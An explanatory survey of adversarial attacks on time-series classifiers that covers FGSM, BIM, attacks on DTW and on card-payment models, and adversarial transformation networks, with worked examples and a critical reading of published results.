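# Adversarial attacks on time-series classifiers: gradient methods, learned generator networks and their failures

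## Time series, their classifiers and the meaning of an attack

A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, such as the voltage between two electrodes on a patient's chest, recorded every few milliseconds. Time-series classification assigns each sequence one label from a fixed list. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) gives the example of a researcher who collects electrocardiograms from healthy patients and patients with heart disease, then trains a model on them to predict whether a new recording shows heart disease. An adversarial attack on this model is a small, deliberate change to a recording that switches the prediction from the right label to a wrong one, for instance from "abnormal" to "normal".

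Research on such attacks began with images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that changes almost invisible to a person could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Work on time series came later. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the field and found one earlier attack on a general time-series classifier, tested on one simulated dataset.

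A univariate series $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ has one real number per time step. A multivariate series has several numbers per step, one for each channel, such as the three axes of an accelerometer. The values can also be ordered by something other than time. Several well-known datasets consist of light spectra of food samples, with the values ordered by wavelength.

### The archives and their scale

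Researchers usually test classifiers, and attacks on them, on two public collections. A group at the University of California, Riverside, released the UCR archive of univariate datasets in 2002. It grew from 16 datasets to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). The UEA archive, named after the University of East Anglia, opened in 2018 with 30 multivariate datasets. One of them, Cricket, records the hand signals of four umpires wearing accelerometers on both wrists. It has six channels, 1,197 time steps and twelve classes (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018, *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*). In March 2026, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues enlarged the UEA archive to 133 problems and renamed it Multiverse in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*.

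The dataset archives used in attack research affect its results. Every series in them belongs to exactly one listed class, although a real umpire, for example, makes no signal for most of a game. A classifier trained on such data cannot reject an input as belonging to none of the classes, so it always assigns a perturbed input to one of them. Results also depend on which datasets are chosen. Dau and colleagues invented a worthless method, which discards the first quarter of every series, and showed that it beat the standard Euclidean distance on all of 20 hand-picked datasets. On the full 85, it won on 19. Results for an attack tested on a handful of datasets deserve the same suspicion.

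Most UCR series are z-normalised, meaning that the archivists subtracted each series' mean and divided by its standard deviation to give it mean 0 and variance 1. Dau and colleagues justify this with GunPoint, a dataset of filmed hand movements. If the camera zooms in or an actor wears higher heels, the raw heights change but the gesture stays the same.

Because of the scaling, a perturbation of 0.1 equals one tenth of the series' original standard deviation. If a heartbeat trace has a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, a perturbation of 0.1 shifts a reading by 0.02 millivolts. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues could therefore use the same value, 0.1, for heartbeats, engine noise and coffee spectra.

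This reading holds well for the older 85 datasets and less well for the rest. According to *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024), some of the 43 datasets added in 2018 were not normalised, including two of the 112 datasets it used. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) had to normalise nine of 85 by hand. Faulty normalisation can be worse than none. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) points out that the sum of the squared values perfectly separates the two classes in ECG200, a heartbeat dataset. A classifier could label these heartbeats without using their shape, and an attack might then succeed by changing the scale of a series, which would reveal little about heartbeats.

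### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides short lists of weights, called kernels, along the series. At each position it multiplies each weight by the corresponding value and adds the products. For the series (0, 3, 1, 0) and the kernel (−1, 0, 1), the first position gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and the second gives −3 + 0 + 0 = −3. The network then sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU), leaving (1, 0), and averages over time to get 0.5.

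Raising the third value of the series by 0.1 raises this output by 0.05. Lowering the first value by 0.1 has the same effect, and small changes to the other two values have none. The list of these sensitivities, (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. An attacker who can compute it knows which way to change the value at each time step.

The two networks that attackers most often choose come from *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016). The fully convolutional network (FCN) has three convolutional layers, with 128, 256 and 128 kernels of length 8, 5 and 3 respectively. It averages each of the last layer's 128 outputs over time and converts the averages into a probability for each class. The residual network (ResNet) stacks nine convolutional layers in three blocks and adds the input of each block to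 its output, which lets gradients pass directly to the early layers. Among eleven methods compared on 44 UCR datasets, FCN had the lowest error on 18 and ResNet on 8, counting ties.

Wang and colleagues scaled their data with the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set. This changes nothing for series that are already z-normalised. On raw data, a perturbation of 0.1 would equal a tenth of the training set's standard deviation, so relative to a recording's own variation, it would be much larger for a nearly flat recording than for one that varies widely.

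### Dynamic time warping

The other common target, 1-NN DTW, is much older and uses no neural network. It stores the training series and gives a new series the label of its nearest neighbour among them. It measures distance by dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches the time axis so that similar shapes line up even when one occurs later.

Let $Q = (q_1, \dots, q_n)$ and $C = (c_1, \dots, c_m)$ be two series. An alignment is a path through an $n$-by-$m$ grid, where cell $(i, j)$ pairs $q_i$ with $c_j$ at a cost of $(q_i - c_j)^2$. The path starts at (1, 1), ends at $(n, m)$ and advances by at most one step in each series at a time. These are the rules that Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, give for the path, and they lead to a recursion for the cheapest total cost $D(i, j)$ of reaching each cell:

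$$D(i,j) = (q_i - c_j)^2 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

with $D(1,1) = (q_1 - c_1)^2$ and cells outside the grid counted as infinite. The DTW distance is the square root of $D(n,m)$. For $Q = (0, 3, 1, 0)$ and $C = (0, 0, 3, 0)$ the grid fills up as follows.

| $D(i,j)$ | $c_1 = 0$ | $c_2 = 0$ | $c_3 = 3$ | $c_4 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| $q_2 = 3$ | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
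| $q_3 = 1$ | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| $q_4 = 0$ | 10 | 10 | 13 | 1 |

Cell (2, 3) pairs the two peaks and adds 0. Its predecessor with the smallest total, cell (1, 2), is also at 0. Cell (3, 4) pairs 1 with 0 and adds 1. The last cell adds nothing, so the DTW distance is √1 = 1. Tracing the minima backwards gives the path (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 4), which matches the peak of $Q$ with the peak of $C$ one step later. The Euclidean distance, which compares the series step by step, is √(0 + 9 + 4 + 0) ≈ 3.6. Users of DTW often limit how far apart $i$ and $j$ may be. If the limit is zero, DTW is the same as the Euclidean distance.

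A small change to the input usually leaves the label from 1-NN DTW unchanged. The label changes only when a training series from another class becomes the nearest. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the label changes, so an attacker can't use it. Karim and colleagues instead train a student network to copy the classifier's outputs and attack the student.

Opinions differed on how much a successful attack on 1-NN DTW would matter. In 2019, Karim and colleagues counted it among the state-of-the-art methods, while Ismail Fawaz and colleagues wrote that nearest-neighbour classifiers were no longer state of the art. Later accuracy figures support the second view. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) reports a mean accuracy on 112 UCR datasets of 75.6 per cent for 1-NN DTW and 83.7 per cent for Proximity Forest, the best of the distance-based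 methods. 1-NN DTW remains a useful target because it is simple, deterministic and works on a different principle from a neural network.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Suppose a classifier $f$ gives a series $x$ its true label $y$. A changed series $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the size of $\delta$. The L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_t \delta_t^2}$, combines the changes across the whole series. The L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_t |\delta_t|$, is the largest change at any single step.

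L-infinity and L2 limits allow quite different changes to a series. FordA, a UCR dataset of engine noise, has 500 time steps per series. A change of 0.1 at every step has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √500 ≈ 2.24. A single spike of height 2.24 has the same L2 norm, but its L-infinity norm is more than 20 times as large, and anyone looking at a plot would probably notice it.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use a looser definition, in which an attack must change the predicted label but the original prediction need not have been correct. They also describe the problem as a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The methods they test instead try to increase the classifier's loss, its measure of error, within a fixed perturbation budget. *GENADA* (2026) distinguishes gradient methods, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method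 (BIM), which compute a new perturbation for each input, from generative methods, which train a network to produce perturbations.

All these definitions assume that the true label of $x'$ is still $y$. Anyone can check this for a photograph of a dog, but checking a spectrum or an electrocardiogram may take an expert, and most experiments rely on the budget $\epsilon$ instead. A small $\epsilon$ makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since some classes may differ by very little.

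### What the attacker knows and wants

Akhtar and Mian define a white-box attack as one with complete knowledge of the target, including its architecture, parameters and training method. In a black-box attack, the attacker may know something about the architecture or the training but never the parameters. Time-series papers use these terms differently. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues call it a black-box attack when they make adversarial examples on ResNet and feed them to FCN, although both networks were trained on the same data. In the stricter black-box experiments of Karim and colleagues, the attacker sees only the predicted label and has no access to the training data. In their white-box attack on 1-NN DTW, the attacker receives class probabilities, which they compute from the distances, but still has to work through a student network.

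Both kinds of black-box attack depend on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made for one classifier also fools another. Whether an example transfers has to be tested, because two classifiers may agree on every ordinary input and still respond differently to a perturbation. A black-box attack may therefore fail because the substitute is poor or because the target is robust.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. With two classes, the distinction disappears for a correctly labelled series because there is only one wrong label. The UEA dataset Phoneme has 39 classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 38 wrong labels and a targeted attack with just one of them.

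### Measuring success

Four measures of an attack are common: the drop in accuracy, the fooling rate (the share of inputs whose predicted label changes), the number of adversarial examples, and the mean squared error between the original and changed series. An imaginary set of ten heartbeat traces, each with one of three possible diagnoses, shows how much these measures can differ.

| Traces | Prediction before the attack | Prediction after the attack |
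|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | wrong | wrong, with a different label |
| 1 | wrong | wrong, with the same label |

Accuracy falls from 70 to 50 per cent, a drop of 20 percentage points, or 29 per cent of the original accuracy. The fooling rate is 50 per cent, because five of the ten predictions changed. Three of the seven traces that were classified correctly before the attack yielded adversarial examples. An attack that turned five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right would have a fooling rate of 100 per cent but leave accuracy unchanged.

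Karim and colleagues note that counting every changed prediction requires no true labels, but they consider it too optimistic because it also counts successes against a classifier that was already unstable or wrong. They count only series that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which gives three in the example above. A raw count also depends on the size of the test set. Three adversarial examples are a tenth of the 30 test series in the UCR dataset Beef but a negligible share of the 8,236 in StarLightCurves.

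Mean squared error measures the size of a perturbation but not its effect on the label. It equals the squared L2 norm divided by the number of time steps, so, like that norm, it does not capture the perturbation's shape. On a series of 100 steps, a change of 0.1 at every step and a single spike of height 1 both have a mean squared error of 0.01. Karim and colleagues report this error and set no fixed budget, whereas Ismail Fawaz and colleagues fix the budget and report accuracy, so one cannot rank the two sets of results by their headline numbers.

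### What the attacker must control

An attacker can most easily add a perturbation to a stored file. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that someone might alter medical records to obtain a reimbursement, or the recorded spectrum of cheap Robusta coffee so that it passes for Arabica. Such an attacker has the complete series and unlimited time to compute the perturbation. The researchers' experiments match this situation, since they modify archived test series.

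Tampering with data in transmission is harder if the values arrive one at a time, because the attacker must change the early ones before seeing the later ones. This constraint is weaker for smart electricity meters, which typically record consumption hourly and report at least once a day, so an attacker who controls the link may see a whole day's readings before passing them on.

An attacker working at the sensor must physically cause the desired readings at the right moment, despite noise. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues mention road sensors and engine diagnostics in this context, and cite the diesel emissions scandal as a real instance. The comparison is loose, because carmakers were suspected of using special emission controls during laboratory tests, which changes the exhaust itself rather than slightly perturbing a classifier's input.

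Continuous monitoring adds a further constraint. A classifier that processes a signal through a sliding window receives the same time step in several successive inputs, so one perturbation has to work in all of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tests this on sensor data from a particle accelerator. A single perturbation, optimised across windows 190 to 205 with an L-infinity limit on each time step and channel, flipped the predictions in that stretch from one crystal state, "channeling", to another, "partial well". The experimenters tried it on one representative trace and judged the result by eye, so it shows that such a perturbation can exist but not how often an attacker would find one.

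## Carrying image and text attacks over to time series

Gradient attacks on images assume that an attacker can change every input value by a tiny amount. This is also true of sensor readings, so the attacks carry over to them almost unchanged. Text consists of discrete words. An attacker can still compute a gradient for a text classifier, but must then replace a whole word, and the nearest available word may be far from where the gradient points. Some sequences, such as a bank's record of card payments, contain both continuous and discrete values.

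### One method for words and numbers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked one model of text and one of numerical sequences. Both were recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. This loop prevents a direct use of the chain rule. Papernot and colleagues therefore wrote the loop out as a chain with one copy of the network per time step, a technique called unfolding, and differentiated the chain. The result is the Jacobian, a table of sensitivities:

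$$J_f[i,j] = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each entry gives the effect of a small change at input step $i$ on output $j$.

The text model labelled film reviews as positive or negative. It had a dictionary of 10,000 common words and represented each word by 128 numbers, called its embedding. The attack on a review has four steps:

1. Select a word in the review.
2. Compute the sign of the Jacobian for each of the word's 128 coordinates. Moving against these signs makes the current label less probable.
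3. Search the dictionary for the word whose difference from the current one best matches the desired signs, and substitute it.
4. Repeat with further words until the label changes.

The match in step 3 is necessarily rough because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible patterns of 128 signs and only 10,000 words to choose from.

The attack nevertheless changed the label of all 2,000 training reviews. The reviews averaged 71.06 words, and the attack replaced an average of 9.18, or about one in eight. In one short review, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough.

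These reviews came from the training set, on which the network's accuracy was 100 per cent. Its accuracy on unseen reviews was 78.21 per cent, and Papernot and colleagues give no success rate for attacks on those. They also left the grammar of the altered reviews to future work. A negative review with nine strongly positive words added may no longer be clearly negative, so the new label may not be a mistake.

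Their numerical model turned an input sequence of ten steps, with five values each, into an output sequence of ten steps, with three values each, so it was not a classifier. The 100 training pairs consisted of random numbers, altered so that each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To change one output value at step 5 and another at step 8, the attacker looked for inputs with a large effect on those outputs and little effect on the rest. Large changes to one value at step 4 and one at step 6 were enough. These inputs come one and two steps before their targets, so the Jacobian correctly reflected the delays built into the data.

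The attack needed no dictionary search here, because any real number is a valid input. But the only evidence is one plotted example, with no success rate. Papernot and colleagues also suggest measuring a perturbation by the number of steps it changes. That suits words, but on a sensor recording it would allow a huge jump at one time step, which a limit on the size of the change at each step would prevent.

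### Card payments

A bank's record of a client lists each payment's amount and merchant category code, such as "drug store". In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that use these records to predict a client's age group, whether the client will leave the bank, or whether a borrower will default. A client can't change old payments but can make new ones, so several of the paper's attacks only append payments to the record. The added payments don't change the client's actual age group, whereas changing a word in a review may change its meaning.

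Fursov and colleagues' version of FGSM picks a payment, moves the embedding of its code along the sign of the gradient, and rounds the result to the nearest real code. A variant called Concat FGSM first appends random payments and then changes only those. The records also contain amounts, but they sorted these into 100 bins, so the attack never makes the small numerical changes that are possible with a sensor reading.

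In the black-box experiments, the attacker trained a substitute network on 35 per cent of the data, while the target was trained on the other 65 per cent. This is a harder test of transfer than letting both networks share their training data. The table shows the fooling rate, in per cent, of Concat FGSM, which appended six payments in the default dataset and four in the others. GRU (gated recurrent unit) and LSTM (long short-term memory) are types of recurrent network, and CNN stands for convolutional neural network.

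| Prediction task | White-box, GRU target | Black-box, GRU target and GRU substitute | Black-box, LSTM target and CNN substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first bank dataset | 100 | 53 | 70 |
| Age group, second bank dataset | 95 | 81 | 20 |
| Client leaving | 65 | 54 | 57 |
| Default | 86 | 56 | 36 |

Without access to the target, the attacker changed fewer predictions in every dataset, but the size of the drop varied widely. With a substitute model of a different type, the fooling rate fell to 20 per cent in one age dataset and rose to 70 per cent in the other. Fursov and colleagues conjecture that recurrent networks give more weight to the latest payments, which would help an attacker who can only add payments at the end.

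They also claim that changing two payments or fewer on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. Their black-box results in which the attacker and the target both use GRU networks contradict this. Eight of those results involve at most two changed or added payments, and only one of the eight has a fooling rate above 80 per cent. The other seven range from 38 to 75 per cent. The fooling rates also include clients the model had already misclassified. In the first age dataset, the GRU target classified only 56.2 per cent of clients correctly before any attack.

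The cost of the extra payments matters to a real attacker. Fursov and colleagues appended a single payment in the first age dataset and varied the limit on its amount. The fooling rate was between 80 and 91 per cent for limits up to 1,000 and between 95 and 99 per cent for limits from 3,000 to 100,000. They see no effect of the amount on the fooling rate, though a small one seems possible. They conclude that the network relies mostly on the merchant code.

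The codes also made the attack easy to detect. Concat FGSM used only 8 per cent of the available codes, and a second network trained to recognise its records was right at least 99 per cent of the time. Another method, Sampling Fool, drew plausible replacement codes from a language model. The detector was right about its records only 42 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But Sampling Fool was usually the weaker attack, and in the first age dataset it replaced about 13 payments per client.

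### FGSM and BIM on sensor data

With continuous values, the rounding step disappears. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues could therefore apply two image attacks directly to time series. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for images. It computes the perturbation in one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, \hat{y})\big)$$

Here $J$ is the classifier's loss and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made the perturbations without using the test labels, so $\hat{y}$ is the network's own prediction. The attack pushes the series away from this prediction, whether or not it was correct.

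For the small convolution in the previous section, the gradient of the output at the series (0, 3, 1, 0) was (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). If a higher output means a higher loss and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, FGSM adds (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0), which raises the output from 0.5 to 0.6. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a time step with a sensitivity of 0.0001 would also change by the full 0.1. Where the sign flips between neighbouring steps, the perturbation jumps by 0.2, and a person may notice the jagged line.

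The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start with $x' = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current $x'$, and add $\alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x', \hat{y}))$ to $x'$.
3. Clip every value of $x'$ to the range from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen number of iterations, $I$, is complete.

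For example, with $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a value that rises at every iteration would reach 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12 above the original, and clipping would reduce the last to 0.10. FGSM computes a single gradient and can run in real time. BIM is slower because it computes $I$ gradients, but it can change direction when the gradient changes.

### Results on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a ResNet for 1,500 epochs on each of 85 UCR datasets, using the archive's own training and test split. They then perturbed the test series using BIM with $\epsilon = 0.1$, leaving its other settings at the defaults in Cleverhans, a software library for adversarial attacks. To test whether the attacks transferred, they gave the same perturbed series to FCN.

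Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that, on average, FGSM reduced ResNet's accuracy by 43.2 per cent and BIM reduced it by 56.89 per cent. For FCN, the reductions were 38.2 and 42.8 per cent. Their wording doesn't make clear whether these are relative reductions or percentage points, but the full table of accuracies they published with their code does. All figures below are accuracies in per cent, and the first row is the mean over all 85 datasets.

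| Dataset | ResNet, no attack | ResNet, FGSM | ResNet, BIM | FCN, no attack | FCN, FGSM | FCN, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 85 | 83.2 | 40.0 | 27.3 | 81.4 | 43.2 | 38.5 |
| FordA | 91.8 | 33.9 | 21.6 | 90.1 | 59.6 | 57.3 |
| Ham | 80.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 71.4 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| Coffee | 100.0 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
| Beef | 76.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 78.9 | 40.5 | 21.9 | 78.7 | 47.5 | 28.8 |

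The reductions are in percentage points. ResNet's mean accuracy fell from 83.2 to 40.0 per cent under FGSM, a drop of 43.2 points, or about 52 per cent of the original accuracy. For BIM, the table gives a drop of 55.89 points, or about 67 per cent of the original, so the printed 56.89 is probably a misprint. BIM is the stronger attack with either figure. It also came out ahead in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two attacks dataset by dataset (p ≤ 10⁻¹⁵).

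In FordA, the engine-noise dataset, the classifier must detect whether a car subsystem has a certain fault. BIM lowered ResNet's accuracy on this dataset by 70.2 points, to 21.6 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing between two equally common classes. In SmallKitchenAppliances, where the classifier must use a day of electricity readings to distinguish a kettle, a microwave and a toaster, accuracy fell by 57 points.

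On Ham, a two-class dataset of measurements from Spanish and French dry-cured hams, BIM reduced accuracy from 80 to 20.0 per cent. This is exactly the accuracy that would result if the attack had flipped every prediction, because only the 20 per cent that were originally wrong would then be right. The accuracies before and after BIM also add up to 100 in several other two-class datasets, including Strawberry, Yoga, Herring, BeetleFly and Wine. On Wine, accuracy fell by only 22.2 points, from 61.1 to 38.9 per cent, although the attack may have flipped every prediction.

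FGSM cut accuracy on Coffee from 100% to 50%, but that figure doesn't show how often Robusta was misclassified as Arabica. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also mapped the test series, placing two series close together if ResNet's last layer gave them similar averages. On the Coffee map, FGSM had moved the series towards the boundary between the classes, while on the Ham map the perturbed series had moved towards the opposite class.

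### What transferred to FCN

FGSM's perturbations lowered accuracy by a mean of 38.2 points on FCN, nearly as much as the 43.2 points on ResNet. BIM lowered ResNet's accuracy by 12.7 points more than FGSM did, but FCN's by fewer than five points more, though that smaller difference was still statistically significant (p ≤ 10⁻⁷). BIM's extra iterations seem to fit the perturbation to the network that supplies the gradients.

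Results varied widely around these means from one dataset to another. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, BIM perturbations designed for ResNet reduced its accuracy to 36.4 per cent, while FCN still classified 88.0 per cent of the same perturbed series correctly. On FordA, ResNet fell to 21.6 per cent and FCN to 57.3, so someone trying to hide an engine fault would often fail if they had designed the attack for ResNet and the classifier was FCN. On the Wafer dataset, however, FGSM perturbations designed for ResNet harmed FCN more, leaving ResNet at 86.6 per cent and FCN at 64.3.

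The setting favours the attacker because FCN and ResNet were trained on the same series, use kernels of the same three lengths and end with the same averaging over time. An attacker who had to collect separate data, as in the experiments on card payments, could expect attacks to transfer less well.

### Where the attacks failed

DiatomSizeReduction was the only dataset on which neither attack lowered ResNet's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 30.1 per cent to 46.7 per cent under FGSM and 34.6 per cent under BIM. At least one in six predictions must have changed under FGSM, so the network was not immune to the perturbation. ResNet had mislabelled about 70 per cent of the series before the attack. Because the attack pushes each series away from its predicted label, it can push a mislabelled series into the right class.

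The network had learned DiatomSizeReduction from only 16 series. In separate experiments, Ismail Fawaz added synthetic training series, and ResNet's accuracy rose to 96 per cent. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 97 per cent, so the classes are easy to separate. The network's failure on this dataset shows that it was badly trained and is not evidence about the robustness of a well-trained network.

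The next table lists six other datasets, which lost the least accuracy under both attacks, followed by three that lost much more.

| Dataset | Time steps | ResNet, no attack | ResNet, FGSM | ResNet, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two_Patterns | 128 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| synthetic_control | 60 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| SonyAIBORobotSurfaceII | 65 | 98.6 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
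| FaceAll | 131 | 85.5 | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| CBF | 128 | 98.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| TwoLeadECG | 82 | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| ShapeletSim | 500 | 100.0 | 53.9 | 36.1 |
| MALLAT | 1,024 | 96.6 | 33.0 | 4.6 |

Two_Patterns, synthetic_control and CBF make up half of the simulated datasets in the archive. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed these classes to look different, so a change too small to see can't turn one into another. But being simulated doesn't protect a dataset by itself, since BIM lowered accuracy by 64 points on ShapeletSim and 92 points on MALLAT, which are also simulated.

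ItalyPowerDemand records electricity demand, and the classifier must tell winter months from summer months. For one series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted, both attacks succeeded only once $\epsilon$ reached 0.3, three times the standard budget. The low losses in the table therefore show robustness to changes of 0.1 and may rise with a larger budget.

A larger budget can also make FGSM worse. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues increased $\epsilon$ on FordA, FGSM's perturbations stopped fooling the network, while BIM brought the accuracy down to almost zero by their account. (Flipping every prediction would have left an accuracy of 8.2 per cent.) The gradient describes the loss only near the original series. Suppose the loss rises as one value increases by up to 0.4 and falls steeply beyond that. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$ lands on the rising slope. With $\epsilon = 1$ it jumps over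 the peak and may land where the loss is lower than at the start. BIM with steps of 0.1 climbs to the peak and then moves back and forth around it.

### Does a short series protect a classifier?

ItalyPowerDemand has the shortest series in the archive and was the second hardest dataset for both attacks. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues explain this by length, since fewer time steps leave the attacker less room for perturbation. A linear classifier offers a simple test of the explanation. Suppose it computes the score

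$$s(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t x_t + b$$

and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. To lower the score as much as possible within the budget, an attacker subtracts $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and adds it wherever the weight is negative. Every step then contributes in the same direction, and the total change is

$$\epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} |w_t| = \epsilon\, T\, \bar{w},$$

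where $\bar{w}$ is the mean absolute weight. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar{w} = 0.02$, the attacker can move the score by 0.1 × 24 × 0.02 = 0.048 on a series of 24 steps and by 0.1 × 500 × 0.02 = 1 on a series of 500. A series with a score of 0.5 would keep its label in the first case and lose it in the second. The longer series gives the attacker nearly 21 times as much influence.

This comparison assumes that scores stay the same size as the series grows, which is unlikely. If the values vary independently with variance 1 and all weights have the same absolute size, the standard deviation of the score is $\bar{w}\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.098 for 24 steps and 0.447 for 500. The attacker's shift is then 0.49 standard deviations in the short series and 2.24 in the long one, so the relative advantage of the longer series is a factor of less than 5 rather than 21.

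The advantage that a longer series gives the attacker can disappear. Suppose every time step contributes equally to the right answer, with each value lying 0.3 on the correct side of the boundary. The score is then $0.3\,T\,\bar{w}$, and the attacker can remove $0.1\,T\,\bar{w}$. That is one third of the score at any length, so sampling the same heartbeat at 500 time steps instead of 24 wouldn't make it easier to attack.

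The assumption of equal weights also fits ResNet poorly, because the network averages over time before it assigns a label. In the small convolution with kernel (−1, 0, 1), a perturbation of 0.1 per step changes the result at any position by at most 0.2, so the average over all positions also changes by at most 0.2, whether the series has 24 steps or 500. Each step in a longer series has less influence on the average. Training may still produce larger weights for longer series, so this argument doesn't rule out an effect of length in a full ResNet.

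The table of accuracies gives some support to each side. Among the five simulated datasets, the three on which the classifier stayed accurate under attack have between 60 and 128 time steps, and the other two have 500 and 1,024. Yet TwoLeadECG has only 82 steps, and BIM reduced accuracy on it from 100 to 0.4 per cent. The datasets also differ in classes, noise and the number of training series, any of which could explain the pattern. Resampling one dataset to several lengths, then retraining and attacking the network at each, would separate the effect of length from that of the other differences.

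## Adversarial transformation networks on images

An attacker who uses FGSM or BIM must compute at least one gradient for every input, and so needs access to the classifier each time. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) instead trained a second neural network, the adversarial transformation network (ATN), to turn any input into an adversarial example for one particular classifier. Training the ATN takes many gradients, but each later attack requires only one forward pass through it and doesn't involve the classifier. If the ATN is no larger than the classifier, this is faster even than FGSM, which needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier.

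Baluja and Fischer tested adversarial transformation networks (ATNs) on handwritten digits and photographs. Their attacks were white-box, because training an ATN passes gradients through the classifier. They were also targeted, with a separate ATN for each target class.

### A loss with two parts

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's list of class probabilities for an image $x$, and let $g$ be the ATN. Training adjusts the weights of $g$ to minimise

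$$\sum_i \Big[\, \beta\, L_X\big(g(x_i),\, x_i\big) + L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, f(x_i)\big) \Big].$$

The input term $L_X$ measures how far the changed image is from the original, here with the L2 norm. The output term $L_Y$ measures how far the classifier's new output is from the one the attacker wants. A larger $\beta$ gives more priority to keeping the images similar and less to changing the label. The classifier's weights stay fixed during training. Training needs no true labels, since the loss depends only on the images and the classifier's outputs.

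The output term $L_Y$ must compare the new output $f(g(x))$ with a distribution that gives the target class the highest probability. If $L_Y$ instead measured the distance between $f(g(x))$ and $f(x)$, an ATN that copied its input would bring both loss terms to zero, the lowest possible loss, without changing any labels. Even with the right output term, copying can still give the lowest loss if $\beta$ is too large. A copy has an input term of zero, so changing the input lowers the total loss only if it reduces the output term by more than $\beta$ times the size of the change.

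### The reranking function

The simplest distribution to aim for gives the target class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Baluja and Fischer preferred one that stays close to the classifier's original output $y$. Their reranking function raises the target class $t$ above the current winner and leaves the other classes in their old order:

$$r_\alpha(y, t)_k = \frac{1}{Z} \begin{cases} \alpha \cdot \max_j y_j & \text{if } k = t \\ y_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

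The parameter $\alpha$ is greater than 1, and dividing by $Z$ makes the values add up to 1. The output term is the L2 distance between $f(g(x))$ and $r_\alpha(y, t)$.

If a classifier outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the target is the third class and $\alpha = 1.5$, the third value becomes 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. Dividing the three values by their sum, 1.95, gives about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The L2 distance from the original output to this distribution is 0.56, compared with 1.16 to the distribution (0, 0, 1). The ATN therefore has to move the classifier's output only about half as far, which should allow a smaller change to the image.

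The drawback is that the target class leads the original by only a small margin. When the classifier is almost certain of the original class, $\alpha = 1.5$ sets the goal at probabilities of about 0.6 for the target class and 0.4 for the original.

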